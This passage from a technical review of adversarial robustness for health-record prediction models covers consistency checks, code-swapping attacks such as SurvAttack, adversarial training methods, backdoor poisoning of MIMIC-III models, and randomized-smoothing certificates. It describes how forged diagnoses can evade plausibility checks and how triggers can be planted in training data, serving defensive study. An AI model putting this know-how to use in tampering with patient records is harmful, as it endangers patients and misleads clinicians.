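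Measurements also cannot distinguish many neighbouring codes. High blood sugar contradicts a record from which someone has deleted diabetes, but no vital sign would reveal that an attacker had replaced chronic airway obstruction (496) with other chronic bronchitis (491.8), as in the heart-failure example. Measurements are often missing too. Intensive-care patients have readings for most hours, but a code from a clinic visit three years ago may have no test result near it. Insurance claims, the data that Ye and colleagues attacked, normally contain neither test results nor notes.

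Notes cover far more diagnoses than measurements do, but they are not independent of the codes, because hospital coders usually assign diagnosis codes by reading the notes. If a doctor writes a false diagnosis in the discharge summary, the coder will copy it and the code will match the note. Comparing the two can therefore expose someone who changed a code after the coder entered it, but not someone who falsified the note. Test results are better evidence because they come from a laboratory rather than the note's author. Prescriptions and procedures fall in between, since the same doctor may have ordered them but a pharmacist or surgeon had to carry them out.

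### How often honest records disagree

Notes and structured data often conflict without any attack. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *EHRCon*, compared 4,101 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes with the database and found that 1,168 (28%) did not match, with a higher share (38%) in discharge summaries. More than half of the mismatches concerned time, and many of these were differences of exactly one hour, perhaps caused by the software. The researchers labelled items only as consistent or inconsistent because either the note or the database could be wrong.

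That study mostly compared numbers and simple events. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included statements that require interpretation, such as whether a patient's condition had improved, and also compared notes with the tables of diagnosis codes. Of 3,497 items in 38 discharge summaries, 1,456 did not match, or about 38 per summary. The three swaps that reversed the heart-failure patient's prediction would be hard to find among so many mismatches.

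Kwon and colleagues also built an automatic checker, EHR-Inspector, in which a language model extracts items from a note and searches the database for evidence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly judged 77% of the items in discharge summaries under lenient grading and 69% under strict grading. Its most common error was stopping the search too early. Newer language models would probably do better, but even a perfect checker would report all 38 mismatches that arose without an attack.

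Mismatches are also common for diagnosis codes. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) found signs that coders had under-recorded some frequent diagnoses by up to 35%. A code an attacker deleted would look just like one of these omissions. The same study could match only about 16% of the assigned codes to the discharge diagnoses section of the summary, partly because many diagnoses probably appear elsewhere in the note, so a false code with no match in that section would not stand out either.

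### Rules about which codes are possible

Some contradictions are visible in the codes alone. CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), the official rules for diagnosis coding in the United States, include "Excludes1" notes, which forbid using certain codes together, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of the same condition.

Insurers already automate checks like this. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses software called the Medicare Code Editor to look for incorrect billing data. The program that sorts hospital stays into payment groups treats the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and procedures as accurate, so another program has to check them, according to the agency that runs Medicare (CMS, 2024). CMS still maintains the editor, and its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) took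 effect in October 2026.

The editor's age limits show how little such rules cover. RapidClaims' *ICD-10-CM coding rules* lists 42 diagnoses for newborns, 125 for patients under 18, 2,543 related to maternity for ages 9 to 64, and 856 for patients aged 15 or over. These are 3,566 of the more than 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, and most of them concern pregnancy and childbirth. The editor also used to compare diagnoses and procedures with the patient's sex, but IMO Health's *FY 2025 Final IPPS Rule* reports that CMS switched off this check in October 2024.

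Age and sex limits would not stop the three swaps in the heart-failure record, because every replacement is a valid code for an adult of either sex. A rule about the order of codes might catch the alcohol code, which puts remission before further abuse, but a patient who relapses would have the same sequence.

Softer checks measure how unusual a code is. A medical ontology arranges codes in a tree, with broad groups at the top and specific diseases below, so a program can measure how far a new code is from the patient's other diagnoses. Co-occurrence statistics give the probability Pr(s | c) that a patient with code c also has code s, and a very low value makes the pair suspicious. Both checks work best against an attacker who inserts a random diagnosis.

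### Attacks that keep the record plausible

*SurvAttack* uses these same tools to choose its changes. It targets models that estimate the time until acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For each code, it considers removing it, replacing it or adding a related one. New codes must come from the same group in the ontology and have a co-occurrence probability above 0.75 with the original code. The attack then ranks the possible removals and additions by

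h = ΔF · e^(λ·SI),

where ΔF is the change in the predicted time, SI is the similarity between the original and altered records, and λ sets how much similarity counts. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that SurvAttack's neural network computes for the two records. The attack carries out the changes in order of rank, testing a replacement whenever it considers a removal. It stops when it reaches its target or when similarity would fall below 0.90.

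The researchers attacked the records of 3,549 patients. They measured the damage with the c-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Survival model | No attack | Random changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

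After the attack, the models ranked almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. This is a worst case, because the attacker could alter every patient's record and knew which patients had developed kidney injury and when. When the attack changed only the records of patients with no recorded kidney injury, the c-index was between 0.21 and 0.48.

Considering plausibility when ranking changes did not weaken the attack. A version that ranked changes only by their effect on the prediction was slightly less effective against three of the models and much less effective against N-MTLR, probably because it reached the limit on lost similarity too quickly.

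A defender who used SurvAttack's similarity measure and threshold would accept every record the attack produces. Similarity can also stay high after many changes. In one patient's record of 44 codes, the attack removed two codes, replaced four and added five. These 11 changes, equal in number to a quarter of the record's codes, shortened the predicted time to kidney injury by 28%, but the similarity was still 0.96.

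However, the researchers did not run SurvAttack against any detector, and a check that uses other data might do better. SurvAttack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. That diagnosis may fit well with a heart patient's other codes, but a real heart attack normally leads to blood tests, an electrocardiogram and treatment. Comparing the codes with test results could therefore expose the forgery even though the codes look consistent. An attacker who expected this check would choose diagnoses that leave fewer traces.

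### An attack that obeys 247 medical rules

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) built medical rules into an attack on a system that chooses which health questions to ask a person and then predicts whether they will die within four years. The data were answers to a US health survey, not medical codes. Liu wrote 247 rules, including limits on values, expected correlations and conditions such as "only women can be pregnant". If the altered answers broke a rule, a program adjusted them until they complied.

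Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible examples, but this is a share of attack settings, not of altered questionnaires. Liu tested six attacks at seven strengths, and 41 of the 42 combinations passed the first check, on value limits. Only 35 preserved the expected correlations, and 40 satisfied all the rules after automatic adjustments. High figures are unsurprising when the attack itself enforces the rules. Some rules, such as those involving blood sugar and blood pressure, also had nothing to check, because neither measure is among the 50 survey answers the system used.

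Average success rates ranged from 33% to 65% across the attacks. These averages include very large changes, such as turning a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old, which Liu admits someone could easily notice. At the lowest strength, the attacks still succeeded on 18% to 37% of the people the system had originally classified correctly. This is modest evidence that an attacker who knows the rules can often satisfy them and still change the prediction.

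### Real patients who break the rules

Stricter rules would stop more attacks but also reject more genuine patients. One of Liu's rules allows chronic obstructive lung disease only in people who have smoked or had harmful exposure at work, but some patients have neither history. Another requires high blood sugar in anyone with diabetes, although good treatment can bring it down to normal. Transgender men can be pregnant, and appendicitis can occur after the appendix is removed because the remaining stump can become inflamed.

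A co-occurrence check that rarely errs on a single pair of codes can still flag many unaltered records, because each record contains many pairs. A record with 60 different codes has 1,770. If the check wrongly flagged only one unaltered pair in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about one in six unaltered records of this size.

A check that treats a diagnosis without a supporting test as suspicious will flag patients who were tested at another hospital. But if the check ignores missing tests, an attacker can add diagnoses wherever the record has gaps.

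A hospital could limit the number of alarms by comparing only a record's most influential codes with test results, prescriptions and procedures. It could also run the check when someone enters or changes a code, while the clinician still remembers the patient, instead of waiting for a billing audit months later. Neither measure would detect a false diagnosis that the rest of the record supports.

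## Training models to resist changed codes

Adversarial training aims to keep a model's prediction from depending too heavily on a false diagnosis that nobody can detect. During training, a program repeatedly alters the records to mislead the model, which learns to give the right answer anyway. This is the standard defence for images. The experiments on categorical data described here used text, financial records and software logs, and the health experiments used measurements, not medical codes.

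### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average loss L, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each record:

min_θ E[ max L(F_θ(V′), y) ]

E is the average over all training records V with their correct labels y. The maximum runs over every record V′ that differs from V in at most ε codes. The label y stays the same whichever codes the attack changes.

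For a logistic regression on codes, the inner maximum is easy to find. Each change moves the score by a fixed amount, so the worst five changes are the five that move it furthest in the wrong direction. In a neural network, the effect of a change depends on the other changes, and finding the worst combination is NP-hard. Training has to repeat this search in every round because the model changes, and an altered record that caused an error earlier may no longer do so.

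Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* that one search for adversarial changes takes 1 to 10 seconds per example. At that rate, a single pass over 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and training needs many passes. A cruder search would be faster, but the model would learn to resist only the changes that search finds.

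### Moving the embeddings instead of the codes

Training can avoid searching over code changes by altering the codes' embeddings instead. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work as they do for images. In the simplest version, the attack can move each embedding anywhere within a fixed distance of its original position.

Xu and colleagues tested this version on a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 15.5% of unaltered reviews and 94.9% of reviews altered by the most thorough word search. After training on shifted embeddings, the figures were 32.5% and 79.7%. The defence doubled the error rate on unaltered reviews, and the network still misclassified most altered ones, probably because the allowed region contains many points that match no word and excludes some real substitutes.

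A method called ASCC restricts the altered embedding to weighted averages of the embeddings of the word's permitted substitutes:

e′ = Σ aⱼeⱼ, with aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ aⱼ = 1

This region always includes every substitute. In the same test, ASCC misclassified 17.8% of unaltered reviews and 34.7% of altered ones.

ASCC could use a medical code's substitute set in the same way. Xu and colleagues object that methods of this kind rely on similar words having nearby embeddings, which may not hold for other categories. If the embeddings of chronic airway obstruction (496) and other chronic bronchitis (491.8) are far apart, the region between them is large and consists mostly of mixtures that no record could contain, and training the model to resist those mixtures would reduce its accuracy.

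### Searching over probabilities

Xu and colleagues developed an attack that works on the entries themselves. It gives each position i in the record a probability distribution πᵢ over the values that the attacker may put there. The search is for distributions π that solve

max E[L(F(V′), y)], subject to Pr(‖V′ − V‖₀ > ε) ≤ δ,

where V′ is a record drawn at random from π, and ‖V′ − V‖₀ counts the changed entries. The drawn records should mislead the model on average, and the chance of exceeding the budget should be no more than δ.

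This replaces a choice between codes with a choice of probabilities, which can change gradually. The limit on the number of changes still has no usable gradient, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

max E[L(F(V′), y)] − λ · max(0, Σ −log πᵢ(vᵢ) − ζ)

Here πᵢ(vᵢ) is the probability of keeping the original value. A code with a 90% chance of staying the same adds 0.11 to the sum, one with a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one with a 1% chance adds 4.6. The penalty starts once the sum exceeds ζ, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

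Drawing a code at random is another step without a gradient. The attack therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which turns the draw into a smooth calculation:

x′ᵢⱼ = exp((log πᵢⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πᵢₖ + gₖ)/τ)

The numbers gⱼ are random noise from a Gumbel distribution. If the attack picked the option with the highest log πᵢⱼ + gⱼ, it would choose each option with exactly the intended probability. The formula replaces that single choice with a mixture of the options, and the temperature τ sets how soft the mixture is.

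Suppose the attack can keep code 496, swap it for 491.8 or delete it, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the noise is −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 gives the mixture 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00, which is almost a plain swap. The attack can then calculate how the loss would change if the probability of swapping were slightly higher. It averages this gradient over several draws of noise, adjusts all the probabilities and repeats. At the end it draws whole records from the final distributions, so the altered records contain real codes rather than mixtures.

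Xu and colleagues tried the attack on intrusion-prevention logs, in which each entry has 20 features with 1,103 possible values each. With five changes allowed, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of entries and took about 15 seconds on average. An exhaustive search did not finish within ten hours. Even if limited to the five most influential features, it would have had to try about 1.6 quadrillion combinations.

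Greedy search is a fairer comparison, and it reached 91.2% in 43 seconds. A greedy search guided by gradients reached 82.4% in less than five seconds. The new attack is therefore moderately better than the existing practical ones. Its main advantage for training is that it can process a whole batch of records at once, and the number of passes through the model does not grow with the budget or the size of the dictionary.

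### The training loop and its results

Xu and colleagues built their defence, PAdvT, around this attack. It starts from an already trained network and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and run the attack on all of them in parallel.
2. Draw altered examples from the resulting distributions.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on these altered examples.
4. Raise λ if the distributions exceed the limit ζ on average, and lower it if they stay below.

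They tested the defence on the film reviews, where the attacker could replace words with synonyms, and on news articles, where the attacker could replace single characters. The table gives the share of texts that each model misclassified. HotFlip, an older method, trains on the replacement that the gradient predicts will be worst for the model.

| Text | Training method | Unaltered | Most thorough search | Probabilistic attack |
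|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 15.5% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Film reviews | HotFlip | 17.4% | 75.2% | 68.1% |
| Film reviews | ASCC | 17.8% | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| Film reviews | PAdvT | 18.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| News | Ordinary | 8.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| News | HotFlip | 14.0% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| News | PAdvT | 14.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% |

PAdvT made the model much less vulnerable, but the model still misclassified half of the altered news articles, and its error rate on unaltered articles rose by about six percentage points. On film reviews, PAdvT did slightly worse than ASCC against the thorough search, but it may be more useful for medical codes because it does not require similar codes to have similar embeddings.

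Xu and colleagues also adapted TRADES, a defence for image models that trains a model to give similar predictions for the original and altered versions of an input. On news, it performed almost the same as PAdvT, so the choice between the two seems to matter little.

A larger training budget protected the model more, but the size of the benefit depended on the attack. On film reviews, raising the budget, ζ, from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the success rate of a genetic attack, which combines and mutates promising changes, from 37.5% to 26.3%. The error rate on unaltered reviews rose from 16.1% to 18.4%. Against the thorough search, the same increase lowered the success rate only from 41.3% to 37.8%. A developer who tested the model with only the genetic attack would overestimate the benefit.

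ζ is also hard to translate into a number of changed codes. By the formula above, ζ = 0.4 would mean that about two thirds of the drawn texts contain no change, so the experiments may have measured ζ on another scale.

Xu and colleagues report defence results only for text. They say they left out the network logs and a set of gene sequences because neither had more than 1,000 samples, but they report 242,467 and 3,190 samples, respectively, in the attack experiments. The 96.6% success rate on network logs measures how strong the attack is, not how well a model trained against it would resist.

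### Reducing sensitivity without generating attacks

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, avoid the inner search. They measure a model's sensitivity to each feature and add a term to the ordinary training loss that penalizes high sensitivity. Their measure, IGSG, combines the established techniques of integrated gradients and smoothed gradients.

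Because an ordinary gradient is a poor guide to adding or deleting a whole code, IGSG uses the integrated gradient, which for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from b to x,

where f is the model's output, x is the input and b is a baseline, such as a record without any codes. It takes account of the entire path from absent to present. A smoothed gradient averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, which evens out local irregularities.

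On average, IGSG training beat the best existing methods by about 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points of accuracy under attack. It did especially well on data with many dimensions, which is encouraging because coded records have thousands. But the averages combine datasets from several fields, so a hospital can't use them to predict how well the method would work on diagnosis codes.

A model trained this way cannot become too specialised in resisting one attack, because its training includes no attacks. But a model that is insensitive to each code alone can still be highly sensitive to a combination, such as the two lung diagnoses in the earlier example. Small gradients can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss a model's weaknesses.

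### Budgets based on cost

All these methods treat each permitted change as equally easy. Kireev and colleagues instead give every change a price and limit the attacker's total spending:

Σ Cᵢ(vᵢ, v′ᵢ) ≤ ε

Cᵢ(vᵢ, v′ᵢ) is the price of changing entry i from vᵢ to v′ᵢ. In the card-fraud data, for example, a Yahoo email address costs 12 cents and a stolen Visa card costs $20. An impossible change has an infinite price, and changing an entry may cost more than changing it back.

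Assigning prices to changes would suit health records because some entries are much easier to alter than others. A clerk entering today's visit can add a diagnosis with almost no effort. Changing a visit from three years ago might require another person's password, and inventing a dialysis session would require matching bills. A developer could express these differences as prices and train the model mainly against the low-priced changes. But medical codes, unlike email addresses, have no market price, so somebody would have to estimate the effort and the risk of getting caught. Kireev and colleagues leave open what happens if the prices are wrong.

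To train a neural network within a cost budget, the method lets each entry become a mixture of its possible values, as ASCC does with embeddings. After every gradient step, the program adjusts the mixtures so that each one's weights add up to one and the total cost fits the budget.

This doesn't work for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to a record and have no gradient to follow. But trees are common for data in tables, where they often beat neural networks. Kireev and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and pass its embeddings to the trees. They alternate between ordinary updates to the network's later layers and adversarial updates to the embeddings. They then merge embeddings that are very close together, because a tree could otherwise separate them. Finally, they train the trees on the merged embeddings in the usual way.

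The table shows the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used tree model. Each dataset had equal numbers of both classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Attacker's budget | Ordinary trees, unaltered | Ordinary trees, attacked | Robust embeddings, unaltered | Robust embeddings, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud | $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
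| Simulated card purchases | $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

On the first two datasets, the attack hardly affects the robust trees, which suggests that they no longer distinguish between values that the attacker can afford to swap. Replacing individual diagnosis codes with CCS categories works in the same way, but the robust trees' groups come from the training data. A hospital could use the method to decide which codes to group. On bank account fraud, however, the grouping reduced accuracy on unaltered data by six percentage points, and Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that such a loss can do more damage than the attacks would.

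Other work on tabular data shows a similar trade-off. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) trained tree models for fraud detection. Their method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowered performance by less than 7% without an attack. *Tabular bench*, a benchmark whose tasks include one from healthcare, reports that models with similar accuracy on unaltered data can differ widely under attack. Some ways of adding synthetic training data raised accuracy on unaltered data but made the models less robust.

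### Experiments on health measurements

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, trained on altered patient records to help models carry over from one group of patients to another, such as from men to women, rather than to resist changed codes. They summarised 17 clinical variables from MIMIC-III as 714 statistics per patient. They then shifted these statistics slightly in the direction that raised the loss and trained logistic regressions on both the original and shifted versions.

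A model trained on men predicted women's deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.799 after ordinary training and 0.828 after adversarial training. Across three prediction tasks and four pairs of groups, training on altered records from the first group improved the transferred model in 11 of 12 cases. Adding altered records from the second group improved it further in nine cases.

Part of this gain may come simply from penalising large weights. In a logistic regression, the worst shift of size ε moves the score by ε·Σ|θⱼ|, so training against it penalises large weights. Developers normally include such a penalty anyway, but Yu and colleagues had removed it from all their models, which slightly lowered performance. They also report the best of several settings for adversarial training. The experiment suggests that adversarial training need not make predictions worse for small patient groups, but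 it included no attacker, so it provides no evidence about resistance to tampering.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, measured resistance to two attacks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a continuous signal. One attack adds faint noise, calculated separately for each recording. The other adds the same smooth curve to every recording, a curve that imitates a real sign of disease, usually of a heart attack.

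A model trained on the noise was 90.2% robust against the smooth forgery, but a model trained on the forgery was only 2.98% robust against the noise, slightly less than the 4.1% of a model trained on neither. This is probably because the forgery is a single pattern, which a model can learn to ignore without becoming more stable in general. Jia and Liao favour training on both attacks, but the resulting model classified only 71.2% of unaltered recordings correctly.

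Signals differ greatly from codes, so the percentages don't apply to codes, but the warning about narrow training probably does. A model trained only on swaps within a CCS category may have learned little about deleted diagnoses.

### Inserted posts and events

A forger could also insert a whole visit. The nearest parallel comes from social media. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2025), in *ROBAD*, trained a model to recognise fake reviewers on Yelp and vandals on Wikipedia from the sequence of their posts, even after the user adds one post designed to look innocent. The model learns from the original and the extended history of each user. An additional loss term pulls the model's internal summaries of these two histories together and pushes those of different users apart:

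−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)) / Σ exp(sim(z, zᵢ)) ]

Here z and z′ are the summaries of a user's original and extended histories, the zᵢ are the summaries in the same batch that z is compared with, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two summaries.

He and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. On Yelp, adding a post written by the language model LLaMA lowered the score from 0.708 to 0.682 with adversarial training, and from 0.678 to 0.631 without it. On Wikipedia, the score fell from 0.701 to 0.697 with adversarial training, and from 0.690 to 0.619 without it.

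These scores are less impressive than they look because half of the Wikipedia users in the data were vandals. A program that flagged everyone would have an F1 score of 0.67, and no added post could lower it. The comparison with and without adversarial training is still informative, but the attacker could add only one post, at the end of a user's history. Someone who forges health records could also put a visit in the middle.

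Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, studied larger insertions in logs of Android app activity. Their attack added harmless-looking events to the logs of malicious apps, up to an injection rate of 40%. The F1 score of DeepLog, an existing detector, fell from 98.7% to 75.3%. With adversarial training, the score fell by 11.4%, while the score of their own method fell by at most 6%.

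The researchers' adversarial training simply added a set of altered logs to the training data, so generating new attacks throughout training might have worked better. Their own method instead filters the input by learning short patterns of events typical of harmful or harmless apps and discarding every event that fits none of them.

Filtering would be riskier in medicine, where an isolated event may be the first sign of a rare disease. Malware is also easier to detect in one respect, because the attacker can hide the events that do the damage but can't remove them, whereas someone who wants to hide a patient's heart disease can delete the diagnosis.

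### A version for codes and visits

A developer could adapt PAdvT to health records by giving each recorded code a probability distribution over 12 options: the code itself, ten substitutes from the same category, and the empty code ∅. The average heart-failure record has 164 codes, so it would have 1,968 probabilities to adjust. The model would represent each visit as the sum of its codes' embeddings, weighted by the Gumbel-softmax mixtures, and gradients would show which probabilities to raise.

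To allow for added codes, the developer could give each visit two empty slots that the attack may fill. With 39 visits and a dictionary of 8,692 codes, however, the slots alone would have almost 680,000 probabilities. It would be more practical to limit the added codes to those that often occur with the patient's other diagnoses, as the SurvAttack study did.

The computation looks manageable. If the attack takes 20 steps and draws noise five times per step, it needs 100 forward and backward passes through the model per record. The greedy search described earlier needs 8,100 predictions per record, though each takes less computation because it needs no gradient.

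Even when done well, this kind of training would not cover inserted visits or forged dates. An inserted visit moves every later visit to a new position and changes the intervals between dates, which no combination of swaps and filled slots can do. To cover inserted visits, the developer would have to add blank visits at random points during training and let the attack fill them. Forged dates also need separate treatment, but gradient steps would work better for dates than for codes because dates can shift gradually.

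A model trained only on swaps within a category remains vulnerable to swaps across categories, but each substitute code added to training lowers accuracy for patients whose code is correct. One way to limit this loss is to train only against the most harmful direction of change, such as changes that make a high-risk patient look healthy. Kireev and colleagues similarly assumed an attacker who wants fraud to pass as honest business, not the reverse. A hospital that also worries about inflated risk scores would have to train against changes in both directions.

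### When the training data are false

Adversarial training alters the training records but relies on the original records and their labels being correct, and data poisoning corrupts these. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) achieved the 97% success rate mentioned earlier by altering less than 5% of the training data.

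Their data covered 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III, with 17 measurements over 48 hours. They first created a trigger, a fixed pattern of small shifts in these measurements. They drew the shifts for each measurement at random, but based them on how its values normally vary together over time, so a patient's height stays nearly constant while blood pressure may rise and fall. They did not fill in missing values, because doing so could have revealed the attack.

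They then added the trigger to the records of some patients who had survived and relabelled these patients as having died. A model trained on the data learned to associate the trigger with death, so adding it to a survivor's record made the model predict death. The opposite attack, which hides a high risk, worked about as well.

The poisoned models performed almost the same as models trained on clean data when records did not contain the trigger. A hospital that tested a poisoned model on ordinary patients would therefore not notice the poisoning. The recurrent network was somewhat harder to poison than the two simpler models, but a stronger trigger and more poisoned records overcame its resistance.

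Joe and colleagues did not test diagnosis codes, but in coded data the trigger could be an unusual pair of harmless diagnoses. Changing the label might even be easier than in their experiment, where the label was whether the patient died, which is hard to falsify. A heart failure model often learns from a label that is itself a later diagnosis code, and someone who can enter codes can also enter that one.

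Adversarial training could strengthen or weaken such poisoning. It changes each record's codes but keeps the label, so it would spread a poisoned record's false label to many similar records. But its changes to correctly labeled records might produce the trigger, which would teach the model to ignore it. This could happen only if the trigger requires no more changes than training allows and uses permitted substitutes. The experiments described here don't show which effect is stronger.

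Detectors also depend on clean data. If the supposedly unaltered records used to train RADAR's autoencoder contain the trigger, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction error will no longer reveal it. Statistics on which codes occur together have the same weakness, since repeated forgeries make a suspicious pair look common. A mathematical proof about the finished model would rule out any trigger within the proof's limit on changes, but it would not correct a prediction learned from false labels.

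Developers can reduce the risk by comparing training labels with a source that the people who enter codes cannot edit, such as a death register or laboratory results. They can also train a separate model for each hospital or coding department and look for patients for whom the models' predictions differ sharply. The second check would work only if the forger had access to just some of the hospitals or departments, and honest differences in coding would also make the predictions differ.

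## Mathematical guarantees for coded records

A model that withstands the attacks in an experiment might still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular record, within a stated limit, alters the model's prediction for that record. Researchers have computed certificates for text, images and citation networks, but apparently not for medical codes. The formulas used for those certificates still show what a certificate for a coded record would require.

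### What a certificate covers

Let B_L(V) be the set of all records that differ from V in at most L codes, where every new code comes from the substitute set of the code it replaces. A model F has a certificate for V at L changes if

F(V′) = F(V) for every V′ in B_L(V).

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition for words in a sentence. A wrong prediction can also be certified, because the proof only concerns whether the prediction changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with predictions that are both correct and certified.

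Robustness is easy to prove for some models, such as logistic regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each code to get the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p. A risk of 0.70 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and a threshold of 0.5 to log-odds of 0. If the five most damaging changes to a record with that risk would lower the log-odds by 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, together they would lower it by 0.80, to 0.05. This is still above the threshold, so no five changes can reverse the prediction. A hospital could have such guarantees today, but logistic regression predicted heart failure less accurately than RETAIN in Choi and colleagues' comparison.

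Models built from decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, also allow efficient proofs of robustness. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) gives certificates that cover joint changes to categorical and numerical data, which would suit records that combine codes with test results.

Neural networks do not allow such a shortcut, and checking all 93 trillion versions of an average record is infeasible. The methods for neural networks instead calculate an upper limit on the damage any permitted change could do.

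### A vote among randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the model's single prediction with a vote. A program makes many copies of the record, changes codes at random in each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common prediction. If an attacker swaps one code, many of the random copies stay the same, so the swap can change only a limited share of the votes.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, show how to calculate the largest possible shift. Suppose every code belongs to a group of ten interchangeable codes. The noise keeps a code with probability a, and otherwise replaces it with one of the nine others, each with probability b = (1 − a)/9. The model predicts heart failure for 95% of the noisy copies of a genuine record, and an attacker then swaps code 496 for 491.8. The two records differ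 only at that position, where a noisy copy can contain the following:

| Code in the noisy copy | Probability, starting from the genuine record | Probability, starting from the altered record |
|---|---|---|
| 496 | a | b |
| 491.8 | b | a |
| One of the other eight | 1 − a − b | 1 − a − b |

The proof uses only the model's 95% vote, so it must hold for every model with that vote, including the worst case. The worst case is a model that predicts heart failure mainly for copies containing code 496, because those copies become rare after the swap.

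With a = 0.8, b is about 0.022. Copies with code 496 can contribute 80 of the 95 percentage points, and copies with one of the other eight codes contribute the remaining 15. After the swap, only about 2.2% of copies have 496, but the other eight codes still contribute 15 points. The vote for heart failure could therefore fall to about 17%, so there is no certificate.

With a = 0.5, b is about 0.056. Copies with 496 contribute 50 points, copies with the other eight codes contribute 44.4, and copies with 491.8 contribute the last 0.6. After the swap, the contributions are 5.6, 44.4 and 5.0, because copies with 496 are now one-ninth as common and copies with 491.8 are nine times as common. The total is 55 points, still a majority, so one substitution can't change the prediction. But the noise changes half the codes, about 82 in an average record of 164.

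The same calculation gives the share of the vote that a prediction needs for a certificate:

| Probability of keeping a code | One substitution | Two substitutions | Five substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.6% | 99.96% | 99.99999% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 61.1% | 69.0% | 83.3% |

Ye and colleagues allow up to five substitutions in their main experiments. A guarantee covering all five is realistic only if the model still predicts well when four in every five codes are random members of their groups.

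That may be less destructive than it sounds if the groups are clinical categories, since a scrambled code stays in its category. With a = 0.1, all ten codes in a category are equally likely, so a noisy copy contains no information beyond the category, and no swap within a category can affect the vote. A model that reads only CCS categories has the same guarantee for any number of such swaps, without voting. Smoothing is in effect a compromise between reading codes and reading categories, and a developer should check that it predicts better than the simpler category model.

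Real categories are also larger, with an average of about 50 diagnosis codes per CCS category. With 49 possible substitutes and a = 0.5, the worst-case vote share after one swap is 0.46 instead of 0.55, and a certificate requires 99% of the vote.

### How many copies the vote needs

A program can't run the model on every possible noisy copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If 950 of 1,000 copies agree, the true share could be as low as about 93% at 99% confidence, which is below the 94.4% needed to certify one substitution. Any certificate based on this limit holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

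Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples in most of their experiments. At a thousand predictions per second, that many copies of a record would take 17 minutes per patient, or three weeks for the 1,848 heart-failure records in Ye and colleagues' test. Even if the model made the same prediction for all million copies, this would only establish that the prediction's share among all possible random copies is at least about 99.9995%, which is too low to guarantee the prediction against five substitutions when a = 0.8.

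By contrast, the worst-case calculation is fast. Bojchevski and colleagues' method takes 2.5 milliseconds for ImageNet pictures because it considers only the positions where the two inputs differ, whereas an earlier exact method took four days. Both methods certified correct predictions for 54% of the pictures against one changed colour value and for 18% against seven changed values.

Smoothing works with any model because it needs only the model's predictions. Its guarantees are pessimistic for the same reason, since they ignore any stability the model already has. The guarantee holds however the developer trained the model, but a model trained only on unscrambled records will seldom give the same prediction for a large majority of scrambled copies. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore add the same noise during training, which a hospital could not do with a vendor's finished model.

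### Different noise for adding and deleting codes

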